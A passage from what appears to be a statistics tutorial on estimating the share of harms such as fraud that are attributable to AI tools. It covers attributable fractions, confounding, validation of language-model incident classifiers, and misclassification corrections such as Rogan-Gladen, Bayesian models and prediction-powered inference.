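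Pirikahu and colleagues used a Beta(1, 1000) prior for prevalence, with a mean of about one ill worker in a thousand. The PAF was 0.14, with a 95% credible interval of 0.05 to 0.23. They then used a Beta(1, 10) prior for exposure instead, which has a mean of 9% and is weighted towards low values. The PAF fell to 0.096, with an interval of 0.007 to 0.206.

In the second calculation, the exposed share of the whole workforce has to lie between the exposed shares among the ill and the well, so the analyst must reject any draw in which it does not. This usually restricts the exposed share to between about 9% and 21%, and most values in that range are possible only if a substantial part of the workforce is ill. The two priors therefore imply very different prevalences, even though the second does not specify one. The difference shows in the PAR estimates, which are 0.13 percentage points with the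 first prior and 2.5 with the second. Dividing 2.5 by the PAF of 0.096 gives an overall risk of roughly a quarter, close to the 27% in the real survey, which is why the second prior gives an estimate closer to the 10% from the original data.

Recruiting more workers would not resolve the disagreement. With unlimited data, the first analysis would settle almost exactly on 13.3%, which is wrong if illness is common. The second would still allow any value from zero to 13.3%. Statisticians call a model like the second one *under-identified* because different values of its unknowns fit the data equally well, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

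When a harm is rare, the problem largely disappears, because people without it make up nearly the whole population. In the bank example, 24.6% of the customers who lost nothing used the AI tool, against 25% of all customers. Using 24.6% in place of 25% changes the PAF only from 20% to 20.4%. For the same reason, when a harm is rare, researchers can use the *odds ratio*, which a case-control study can estimate, in place of the relative risk. In the abattoir data the illness is common, so the odds ratio of (22 × 251)/(25 × 82), or 2.69, is well above the relative risk of 1.90.

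In a cohort study, by contrast, a researcher who recruited 47 exposed and 333 unexposed workers by design could estimate both risks, and so the relative risk of 1.90, but not the exposed share of the population. With that relative risk, Levin's formula gives a PAF of 4.3% if 5% of workers are exposed and 21% if 30% are. The simplest remedy is to put a prior on the exposed share and combine it with independent draws from Beta(23, 26) for the exposed risk and Beta(83, 252) for the unexposed risk. A prior on the illness's prevalence also works, but the overall risk has to lie between the two groups' risks, here about 25% and 47%, so a prior that made the illness rare would contradict the data.

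For AI tools, a prior on exposure may come from a usage survey or a company's count of active users. The prior should be about as wide as the real uncertainty in that source, because the cohort data will not correct it.

### Confounding and Levin's formula

All these calculations assume there is no confounding, but often there is. Customers who like to speculate may be more likely both to use an AI investment tool and to fall for a fraudulent scheme. Their liking for speculation is then a *confounder*, and it accounts for part of the difference in fraud rates between users and non-users.

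The standard remedy is an *adjusted* relative risk, which compares users and non-users who are alike in the confounders. Many analysts then put it into Levin's formula, but Talbot and colleagues point out that this gives the right answer only if there is no confounding or the exposure has no effect.

Ferguson and colleagues show the bias in an invented population where 45% of people have high blood pressure. High blood pressure raises the risk of a disease by half in both physically active and inactive people, so the adjusted relative risk is 1.5. The overall risk is 15%, and without high blood pressure it would be 12%. The true PAF is therefore 20%, but using 1.5 in Levin's formula gives 18.4%.

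Levin's formula gives the wrong answer here because it assumes that, without the exposure, exposed people would have the same risk as the population as a whole, which is 12%. But people with high blood pressure are also less active, so their risk would be 13.3% even without high blood pressure. Raising this higher baseline by half causes more cases, so Levin's formula underestimates the number caused by high blood pressure.

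If C is the adjusted relative risk divided by the unadjusted one (RRu), the ratio of Levin's answer to the true PAF is

C × [1 + e(RRu − 1)] / [1 + e(C × RRu − 1)]

The ratio is 1 when C is 1, and it moves further from 1 as confounding gets stronger or the exposure gets rarer. Ferguson and colleagues consider the bias generally small and probably minor compared with other errors, such as inconsistent measurement of exposure and disease. That is less reassuring for a new AI tool that few people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a bank's customers use a tool, that its users lose money four times as often as other customers, and that the adjusted relative risk is 2. The true PAF is 8.7%. Levin's formula gives 4.8% with the adjusted relative risk and 13% with the unadjusted one. Both estimates are within about four percentage points of the true value, but the first is about 45%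 too low and the second about 50% too high.

The unadjusted relative risk can even make a harmful tool appear protective. If cautious people favour the tool, users may lose money less often than non-users.

Miettinen's form avoids the problem, because it applies the adjusted relative risk only to cases that were actually exposed. An analyst who doesn't know the exposed share of cases can work it out from the exposed share of the population and the unadjusted relative risk:

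PAF = [e × RRu / (1 + e(RRu − 1))] × (1 − 1/RRc)

where RRc is the adjusted relative risk. In the blood pressure example, RRu is 1.83, so the first factor is 0.6, the second is one third, and the PAF is 20%. The formula also appears in Ferguson and O’Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, but without the "− 1" in the first denominator, which would give 15% here.

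Both relative risks usually come from published studies of other populations. The unadjusted one is especially unlikely to transfer, because it depends on how the confounders are distributed in the population studied. An analyst who can get the exposed share of cases from an incident register doesn't need the unadjusted relative risk.

Even this formula assumes that the relative risk is the same at every level of the confounder. When Ferguson and colleagues changed their example so that high blood pressure multiplied the risk by 1.5 in active people but by 3 in inactive ones, the true PAF was 38.5%. The formula gave 34.6% with the overall relative risk of 2, and Levin's formula gave 31%. The formula should use the relative risk among exposed people, which is 2.25 here, but published studies seldom report it.

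An analyst with data on individuals needs neither formula and can instead use standardisation, which Ferguson and O'Connell describe. The analyst fits a model of each person's risk given exposure and confounders, uses it to predict everyone's risk at their actual exposure, and then predicts it again as if no one were exposed. The PAF is the proportion by which the total predicted risk falls. This works only if the analyst has measured enough of the confounders, the model is right, and people of every kind have some chance of being unexposed. If nearly all heavy speculators use the tool, for example, there are hardly any non-users among them from whom to estimate what the others would have lost without it.

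With one confounder that has two levels, the Bayesian version of the four-cell calculation uses eight cells. For each draw from their Dirichlet posterior, the analyst computes the unexposed risk at each level, averages the two risks, weighted by each level's share of the population, and compares the result with the overall risk. The interval then also includes the uncertainty about the confounder's distribution. With more confounders, many cells will be empty or nearly empty, and a regression model has to replace the separate risks.

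Studies that follow people over time need different methods, because some people leave before the study ends. Analysts often use Levin's or Miettinen's formula with a *hazard ratio*, which compares the rates at which harm occurs among people not yet harmed. Talbot and colleagues tested four such calculations in five simulated scenarios. All four were biased, and their 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely, even in the scenario where nobody left early and there was no confounding.

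The paper's own method estimates the share of people in the whole sample harmed by a given date, allowing for those who left. It then estimates the same share among unexposed people, giving more weight to those whose characteristics made exposure likely, so that they stand in for the exposed. This method performed well unless people at higher risk also tended to leave sooner. A method based on the Cox model, a standard regression model for time-to-event data, handled that case but failed when the hazard ratio changed over time. For a bank whose riskiest customers often close their accounts, the Cox method would be the better choice if the tool's effect on the rate of losses stays about the same throughout the period.

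## Measuring how often an incident classifier is wrong

The calculations for the abattoir workers treated the blood test as accurate, but an analyst who sorts thousands of fraud complaints with a language model can't assume the model is accurate. She needs its sensitivity and specificity to judge and correct the AI-linked share she gets from it. She can estimate them from a *validation sample*, a set of records whose true category someone has established by a better method.

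### Who decides, and on what evidence

The best reviewers are subject experts, such as fraud investigators, who had no part in writing the classifier's instructions. At least two should label each record independently, because the analyst can't tell how consistent a single reviewer is. Reviewers need the written definition of AI involvement and the option to answer "cannot tell". The analyst should keep the "cannot tell" records, because the classifier is likely to make more mistakes on them and dropping them would make it look more accurate than it is. She can count them as AI-linked in one calculation and as not AI-linked in another, and report both results.

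Reviewers should also label each incident before they see the classifier's label, because people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers instead recorded whether they agreed with a language model's labels for a sample of 100 AI incidents. This design probably overstates the model's accuracy.

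A classifier's estimated error rate can depend heavily on whether the reviewer checking it labels incidents before or after seeing its output. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, sorted security incidents involving language models into 20 risk categories. One reviewer labelled 1,200 of them from the text alone, then looked at the votes of three language models and chose a final label. The models' consensus differed from the reviewer's first label in 75% of cases, but from the final label in only 46%. The consensus therefore has an error rate of about 75% if the first labels are treated as correct, and 46% if the final ones are. Some of the reviewer's changes were probably corrections and others deference to the models.

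What the reviewers read matters even more. From a written complaint, they can judge whether the classifier understood the text, but they often can't tell whether the caller really used a cloned voice. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used a model to search five million Texas police crash reports for pregnancies. Compared with blind human readers, the model had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity that rounds to 100%. But the reports mentioned only about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics, so the model missed about 97% of pregnancies even though it found almost every one that an officer wrote down.

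For voice-clone fraud, better evidence than the complaint might be a recording of the call, equipment seized from the offender or a follow-up interview with the victim. If the reviewers have only the complaint, the error rates measure how well the classifier finds *reported* AI involvement, and the analyst has to say so.

### Sampling by flag or by true status

The easiest way to draw a validation sample is to take some records that the classifier flagged and some that it did not. In an invented file of 10,000 complaints, the classifier flags 600. Reviewers read 300 flagged and 300 unflagged complaints, chosen at random:

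| | AI-linked | Not AI-linked | Total read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (600 in the file) | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Unflagged (9,400 in the file) | 3 | 297 | 300 |

The rows give the predictive values directly. Of the flagged complaints, 80% are AI-linked, and of the unflagged ones, 99% are not. The columns don't directly give the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on the full file, because half of the sample is flagged but only 6% of the file is. Reading them that way would give badly wrong figures of 240/243, or 99%, for sensitivity and 297/357, or 83%, for specificity.

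The analyst first has to scale each row up to the full file. Each flagged complaint that the reviewers read represents two in the file, and each unflagged one represents about 31. The file therefore contains an estimated 480 AI-linked complaints that the classifier flagged and 94 that it missed, so the classifier's sensitivity is 480/574, or 84%. The same calculation gives a specificity of 98.7%.

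The sensitivity estimate depends on only three missed complaints. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the proportion of unflagged complaints that are AI-linked runs from 0.4% to 2.9%. This implies 34 to 271 missed complaints in the whole file, so the sensitivity could be between about 64% and 93%. Reading more unflagged complaints narrows this range. Concentrating on the complaints most likely to have been missed, such as those that mention a familiar voice, is more efficient, as long as the analyst records how heavily she sampled each group. Rafe and Das sampled reports according to the probability their model gave each one. They also ran the model on about 500,000 of the reports that an initial keyword search had not selected, to estimate what the search had missed.

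The analyst can also sample by true status, starting with complaints whose category is already certain, such as 200 in which police recovered the cloned audio and 200 in which the offender admitted to imitating the voice himself. The proportion of each group that the classifier flags gives its sensitivity and specificity without any scaling. These proportions do not give predictive values, which depend on the mix of categories, because the analyst chose the 50:50 mix. The main danger is that proven cases are clearer than ordinary complaints, which inflates both rates.

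A simple random sample provides all of these measures, but it is wasteful when AI-linked records are rare. If they make up 2% of the file, a sample of 500 will contain about ten.

Some records may also count for more than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that error rates from an unweighted sample are misleading if widely seen posts count for more and are also harder to classify. Similarly, an analyst estimating the AI-linked share of money lost should weight each validation record by the size of the loss, since the classifier may do worse on large, complicated frauds.

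### When error rates carry over

Unlike predictive values, sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on the share of records that are AI-linked. They carry over to another file if its AI-linked records are as easy to recognise, and its other records as easy to rule out, as those in the validation sample.

A classifier's sensitivity and specificity often change over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of AI-linked complaints mention a fake or computer-made voice, and the classifier catches 98% of these. The other 20% say only that the caller sounded exactly like the victim's son, and the classifier catches 40% of them. Its overall sensitivity is 86%. If cloning improves so much that half the victims never suspect a fake, sensitivity drops to 69% with no change to the classifier. Specificity can fall in the same period if news coverage leads people fooled by human impostors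 to blame AI. The old measures then no longer apply, and the analyst needs newly labelled records.

Labelling more of the old records would narrow the interval, but it would still require the assumption that error rates are the same in those records and the ones being corrected. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), for example, 288 audited items were available to correct ratings of 300 others, and even a larger audit would have required this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes it on a much larger scale, applying error rates from 164 labelled pairs of peer-review comments to 65,704 pairs.

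Validating a sample from each year is the safest way to estimate a trend over several years, because a change in the classifier's error rates can otherwise look like a change in AI use. A new model version or a reworded prompt is in effect a new classifier, so it needs its own validation.

### How many records to label

The number of records of each kind limits what a validation sample can show. If the classifier catches 90% of the AI-linked records in the sample, a uniform prior gives these intervals for its sensitivity:

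| AI-linked records caught | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 59% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

Perfect agreement on a small sample can also mislead. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer and the author independently sorted 20 AI incidents into categories and agreed on all of them. With a uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that their long-run rate of agreement is above 87%, so they could still disagree on about one incident in eight.

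Specificity usually takes the most labels to measure, because false flags easily outnumber true ones when AI-linked records are rare. If the classifier flags none of 100 records that are not AI-linked, its false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%. The analyst would need about 300 such records with no false flags to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally sure that it is below 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% is too high for very rare categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* gives the example of a category containing one item in 1,000, where that rate makes about half of the flags wrong.

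### What published checks have found

Most published checks of AI incident classifiers report agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. The usual statistic is *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 records as AI-linked, and both mark 5 of the same records. They agree on 90 records but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If they had each marked 50 records and again agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.8. Kappa therefore depends on how common the category is. It also treats misses and false alarms alike, so calculating sensitivity and specificity requires the underlying counts.

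MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot with ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified each incident under five schemes: severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, type of risk and subtype of risk. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. MIT compared the labels from eight language models with these.

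The reviewers often disagreed. They scored 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Four of the eight models scored below zero against the consensus on the EU risk level, which is worse than chance. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on every scheme.

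That success is weak evidence about other incidents, because MIT tested the new prompt on the same ten incidents used to write it. The sample is also so small that relabelling one incident changes the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points for three of the schemes. MIT plans a larger study and intends to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for testing.

MIT tells users of the tracker that the tool agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. A tool can meet this standard while being less accurate than either expert. Suppose two experts each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on only 68% of the questions. If the consensus they reached through discussion were always right, a model would meet the standard by answering 68% of the questions correctly.

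A more basic problem for estimating a PAF is that all ten incidents came from a database that accepts only AI incidents, so the pilot could not measure how often the models would mistake an ordinary fraud for an AI-linked one.

Mengesha and colleagues made an equally small check of the program they use to match incidents to a question. Three people labelled a sample of its results on injuries from autonomous vehicles, and four labelled a sample on chatbots and self-harm. On whether an incident matched overall, the average kappa between the program and a person was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between two people. But on whether the specified harm had occurred in the vehicle incidents, kappa was only 0.51 between the program and people, compared with 0.80 between people. One person agreed perfectly with the program about chatbots, possibly because its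 labels had leaked. Mengesha and colleagues call this a sanity check with negligible statistical power. They also drew the sample according to the program's output, so the kappas would probably differ for the database as a whole.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, had a language model assign up to five of 32 types of response, such as a lawsuit or an investigation, to each of 6,893 incident records. Two people labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them. This is good evidence that the model applies the categories much as people do. But both people and the model worked from lists of actions that a model had already extracted from news articles, so these figures do not measure what the extraction missed or got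 wrong.

The largest of these checks, Lambros and Wilson's, covered 1,200 incidents and had less reassuring results. The proportion of correct labels ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst, so an average would have been a poor guide to any single category. About 38% of the incidents belonged in none of the categories, but the classifier used for the published ranking always assigned one. A newer model identified 49% of these incidents as out of scope. This figure is the closest any of these checks comes to measuring specificity, and it suggests that a model that sorts AI incidents well may still be poor at rejecting records that don't belong.

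### When the reviewers are wrong too

A few mistakes by reviewers can make a good classifier seem inaccurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are AI-linked and a perfect classifier flags exactly those 20. If the reviewers correctly identify all 20 but wrongly label 2% of the other records as AI-linked, they will count about 40 AI-linked records. The classifier will appear to have a sensitivity of about 50%.

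One remedy is to have experts grade human and machine labels without knowing which is which. *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of this kind. Two experts gave GPT-4's labels for 11 incidents an average of 7.7 out of 10, and human labels for 9 incidents an average of 7.2. The difference is too small, and the sets of incidents too different, to show that GPT-4 was better. But some of the human labels contained typing errors and wrong locations, so they were clearly not a perfect standard.

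*Latent-class methods* treat the true category as unknown for every record. The standard Bayesian version comes from medicine. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, studied 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal who had taken two tests for a parasitic worm, neither reliable enough to serve as the truth. Stool examinations were positive for 25% of them, and blood tests for 77%.

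Two tests with yes-or-no results sort people into four groups. Once the total is fixed, only three of the four counts are independent, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. The model is therefore under-identified, and its estimates depend on priors as well as data. Joseph and colleagues asked experts for plausible ranges, such as 5% to 45% for the sensitivity of the stool examination and 90% to 100% for its specificity. They estimated a prevalence of 76%, with a 95% credible interval of 52% to 91%. When they widened the experts' ranges by ten percentage points, the lower end of that interval fell to 41%. The data barely changed the estimated specificity of the blood test, whose posterior interval of 36% to 95% was almost the same as its prior.

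Three tests supply seven pieces of information for seven unknowns, so priors are no longer essential. The standard method assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the true category. Three language models would probably violate this assumption, because they are trained on similar text and a vague complaint is hard for all of them, so running three models is unlikely to remove the need for human reviewers. In Lambros and Wilson's study, the reviewer overruled the consensus of three models on 553 of the 1,200 incidents.

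Another invented example, this one extreme, shows how shared errors can bias the estimates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 complaints are AI-linked, but 80 of those 200 contain no hint of it. Three models all flag the other 120 and nothing else. Because the models agree perfectly, a latent-class analysis would put the AI-linked share near 12%, when it is really 20%, and each model's sensitivity near 100%, when it is really 60%. Adding a fourth model that missed the same 80 complaints would make these estimates look more certain without correcting them.

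### Records from before the tool existed

An analyst can measure specificity without human judgement by running her classifier on complaints from before anyone could have used the tool. None of these can be AI-linked, so every flag is false. For example, she might run it on 5,000 complaints about scammers posing as relatives in trouble, all from well before voice cloning was available. If it flags 60 of them, its false-positive rate on those records is 1.2%, with a 95% credible interval of about 0.9% to 1.5%. Reviewers would have to read thousands of recent complaints to achieve the same precision.

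The cut-off date for this test has to precede the first plausible use of the tool, not just its popularity. Criminals were already using a cloned voice in the US$35 million fraud of 2020. "Voice cloning" has a usable starting point, but "any use of AI" hardly does, because banks and websites have used some form of AI for decades. The analyst should also remove dates and other clues to the period from the records. Otherwise a language model may leave an old complaint unflagged because of its date, which would make the model's specificity look better than it is on current records.

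A false-positive rate measured on old complaints may be too low for today's. Few victims in 2010 would have written that the caller must have used AI, but victims of human impostors may well write it now. The analyst can look for this change by comparing the false-positive rate across several early years and by having reviewers investigate some recent complaints in which the victim blames AI. She also needs a validation sample of recent records to estimate sensitivity, because the old ones contain no AI-linked cases.

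## Correcting the AI-linked share of recorded incidents

Once an analyst knows how often her classifier is wrong, she can correct the share of records that it flags. This requires only records of the harm, such as a file of fraud complaints. The result is the AI-linked share of records, which will differ from the AI-linked share of incidents if victims of AI-linked fraud are more or less likely to complain than other victims.

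### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

A classifier flags some of the records that are AI-linked (its sensitivity) and some of those that are not (its false-positive rate). The share of the whole file that it flags is therefore

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

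Rogan and Gladen published this formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator is the flagged share minus the share the classifier would flag if no records were AI-linked. The denominator is how much the flagged share rises when the true share goes from zero to 100%. It equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of classifier quality called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses.

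In an invented example, a language model reads 10,000 fraud complaints and flags 1,200 of them, or 12%, as using voice cloning. In a validation sample, it flags 160 of 200 complaints that truly involved voice cloning and 20 of 400 that did not. Its sensitivity is 80%, its false-positive rate is 5%, and the corrected share is

(12% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 9.3%

The arithmetic confirms this. If 933 of the complaints are AI-linked, the model flags 80% of them (747) and 5% of the other 9,067 (453), for a total of 1,200 flags.

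*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that the flagged share is too high when the true share is below a threshold and too low when it is above. The threshold is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, here 5%/(5% + 20%) = 20%. The flagged share also changes by only 0.75 percentage points for each point of change in the true share, so a chart of raw flags would understate growth in voice cloning by a quarter, even if the error rates stayed constant.

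### Where the uncertainty comes from

An analyst who ignored the classifier's errors would report 12%, with a 95% interval of 11.4% to 12.6%. That interval allows only for chance variation in which complaints are in the file. Adding more complaints would narrow it but leave it centred on the wrong value.

The corrected share depends on three estimates, each with its own sampling error. Write f for the flagged share, π for the corrected share, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. With n complaints in the file, and m₁ AI-linked and m₀ other complaints in the validation sample, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

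[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share (10,000 complaints) | 0.0000106 | 9% |
| Specificity (400 complaints) | 0.0000976 | 85% |
| Sensitivity (200 complaints) | 0.0000070 | 6% |

The three terms add up to 0.000115. Dividing by 0.75² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 6.5% to 12.1%, more than four times as wide as the naive interval.

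Specificity dominates because it applies to the 91% of complaints that are not AI-linked. If the false-positive rate were really 6% instead of 5%, the corrected share would fall by about 1.2 points. An error of one point in the sensitivity would change it by only about 0.1 points. The analyst should therefore spend most of any extra effort on complaints that did not involve AI:

| Extra work | 95% interval |
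|---|---|
| None | 9.3% ± 2.8 points |
| Run the classifier on 90,000 more complaints | ± 2.7 points |
| Label 400 more AI-linked complaints | ± 2.7 points |
| Label 400 more complaints without AI | ± 2.1 points |

Such labels are easy to get from complaints made before voice cloning existed. If the classifier also flagged 5% of 5,000 of these complaints, the interval based on those alone would shrink to ± 1.3 points. This assumes that the rate still holds for today's complaints.

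Lee and colleagues also propose a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two groups. In this example, the rule gives about 3.7 complaints without AI for each AI-linked one, compared with two in the validation sample. Dividing the same 600 labels this way would narrow the interval only from ± 2.8 to ± 2.7 points, so the total number of labels matters more here than the exact split.

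The correction isn't always worth the variance it adds. If the true share were 20%, the raw flagged share would be right on average, and correcting it would only add noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 epidemiological analysis in which corrected estimates could have a larger average squared error than uncorrected ones. But an analyst doesn't know beforehand whether the true share is near 20%, and at almost any other value, an interval based on the raw share would be far too narrow.

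### The Bayesian version

Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, publish a Bayesian model for the same problem that takes only a few lines of code. For the fraud complaints it works like this:

1. Draw a possible AI-linked share from the prior, here a flat Beta(1, 1).
2. Draw a possible sensitivity from Beta(161, 41), which is a flat prior updated with the 160 hits and 40 misses in the validation sample.
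3. Draw a possible false-positive rate from Beta(21, 381), which reflects the 20 false flags and 380 correct rejections.
4. Use the flagged-share equation to work out how many flags these three values would produce.
5. Weight the combination by how probable exactly 1,200 flags out of 10,000 would be if its values were true.
6. Repeat many times. The weighted draws of the AI-linked share are its posterior.

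Three invented draws show how the weights work. The last column compares each weight with that of a combination that predicts exactly 1,200 flags.

| AI-linked share | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Expected flags | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 80% | 5% | 1,175 | 0.74 |
| 12% | 80% | 5% | 1,400 | practically 0 |
| 12% | 80% | 3% | 1,224 | 0.76 |

A share of 12% fits the 1,200 flags if the false-positive rate is only 3%. But only about one draw in 100 from Beta(21, 381) is that low, so shares of 12% or more have little posterior probability. In practice, software replaces this weighting with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of algorithms that sample mostly from plausible combinations and so waste fewer draws.

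The posterior mean is about 9.1%, with a 95% credible interval from about 6.0% to 11.7%. The interval extends further below the mean than above it because the false-positive rate can exceed 5% by more than it can fall below 5%.

The prior on the AI-linked share still matters with 10,000 complaints, because the error rates are estimated from only 400 labels. A Beta(1, 49) prior, which has a mean of 2%, would lower the estimate by about a percentage point. An analyst with no validation sample can replace the distributions in steps 2 and 3 with distributions based on expert judgement about the error rates, but the interval will then be only as reliable as that judgement.

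### When the flagged share is close to the false-positive rate

Suppose the same classifier flags only 400 complaints in another file of 10,000. The corrected share is (4% − 5%)/75%, or −1.3%, which is impossible. The corrected share is negative whenever the flagged share is below the estimated false-positive rate, and it exceeds 100% whenever the flagged share is above the estimated sensitivity.

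The negative estimate may be due to chance, since 20 false flags among 400 complaints are compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 3% to 8%. The classifier may also make fewer false alarms in this file than in the validation sample. Negative estimates are usually truncated to zero, but a reader could easily take the resulting "0%" as evidence that no complaints involved voice cloning. The untruncated 95% interval runs from −4.3% to 1.6%, so the share could still be above 1%.

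Truncation also makes estimates too high on average, because it raises low estimates without lowering high ones. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*, simulated samples of ten people from a population of 100 in which 10% had a disease. With a test that had 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the truncated estimates averaged 13.7%.

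The Bayesian model can't produce a negative share. For the file with 400 flags, its posterior is highest at zero and declines from there, with 95% of the probability below about 1.5%. This is more useful than a truncated zero, but it has two drawbacks. The posterior mean is about 0.6%, so an analyst who averaged such means over twelve monthly files could report a small positive share even if nobody had used voice cloning. The model also fits the data by lowering the false-positive rate to below about 4%, although the validation sample showed 5%. If the classifier behaves differently on this file than on the validation sample, the posterior won't show the conflict.

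Flor and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to check whether the error rates apply before correcting the estimate. They mention an Australian study of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that reported only uncorrected test results. Correcting them would have given two age groups a negative prevalence.

### Bayesian and conventional intervals compared

Flor and colleagues simulated nearly a million data sets to compare the Bayesian interval with five conventional ones. They chose 1,000 combinations of true share, error rates and sample sizes. Sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 100%, and the validation sample for each ranged from 50 to 5,000. They generated 1,000 data sets from each combination and measured each interval's coverage.

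Coverage was close to 95% for the Bayesian interval and for Lang and Reiczigel's conventional one. The other four fell well short, each with coverage below 95% in at least three quarters of the combinations. Three of these four methods treat the error rates as exactly known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, allows for uncertainty in them but assumes that the estimate is normally distributed. Without truncation, the Rogan-Gladen formula gave an impossible share in 4% of the data sets, though that figure depends on the combinations simulated.

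Ge and colleagues report exact coverage figures for a simpler problem, in which the error rates are known. With a true share of 10%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, they drew samples from a population of 100:

| Sample | Wald interval | Adapted Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 76.7% | 97.6% |
| 30 people | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| 50 people | 93.9% | 95.1% |

The 6.5% to 12.1% interval for the fraud complaints is a type that did badly in Flor and colleagues' simulations. Lang and Reiczigel's method, which Lee and colleagues recommend for language models, adds a few imaginary observations to each count and shifts the interval's centre slightly. It gives 6.2% to 12.0%, so the choice of method makes little difference with this many labels. With only 20 or 30 labels of each kind, an analyst should use the Bayesian interval or Lang and Reiczigel's.

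### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimator needs separate error rates for AI-linked and other records. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the classifier's average error. Reviewers label a random sample of the file by hand. The analyst measures how much the classifier overstates or understates the AI-linked share in that sample, then corrects the flagged share in the rest of the file by that amount.

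Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 600 of the 10,000 complaints and find that 60 involved voice cloning. The classifier flags 48 of those 60 and 27 of the other 540, a total of 75, so it overcounts by 15 in 600, or 2.5 percentage points. It flags 1,125 of the remaining 9,400 complaints, or 12.0%, so the PPI estimate is 12.0% − 2.5% = 9.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the classifier:

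estimate = hand-labelled share + λ × (flagged share in the rest − flagged share in the sample)

If λ is 0, the analyst ignores the classifier and reports the 10% that the reviewers found. If λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the flags match the true labels. Here it is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 9.7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels, an equally precise method needs no λ. In the sample, 64% of flagged complaints and 2.3% of unflagged complaints involved voice cloning. Applying these percentages to the 1,200 flagged and 8,800 unflagged complaints in the whole file gives 969 AI-linked complaints, or 9.7% again.

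With the same 600 labels, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 10.0% | ± 2.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 9.3% | ± 2.7 points |
| PPI | 9.5% | ± 2.1 points |
| PPI++ | 9.7% | ± 1.8 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen in large samples whenever the hand-labelled records are a random sample of the file. PPI's advantage in precision is largest when the classifier is poor. They tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, using language models to predict the votes. With human labels for only 10% of about 400 to 500 comparisons, the 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Those from Rogan-Gladen averaged 76 to 96 points, which is too wide to be of practical use.

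In the fraud example, Rogan-Gladen is also less precise than using the hand labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming a random sample of hand labels, an unlimited supply of machine labels, and equal sensitivity and specificity. The corrected machine labels are more precise than the hand labels alone only if sensitivity and specificity both exceed about 85% when the true share is 50%, or about 93% when it is 10%. None of the seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

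### When the validation sample does not match the file

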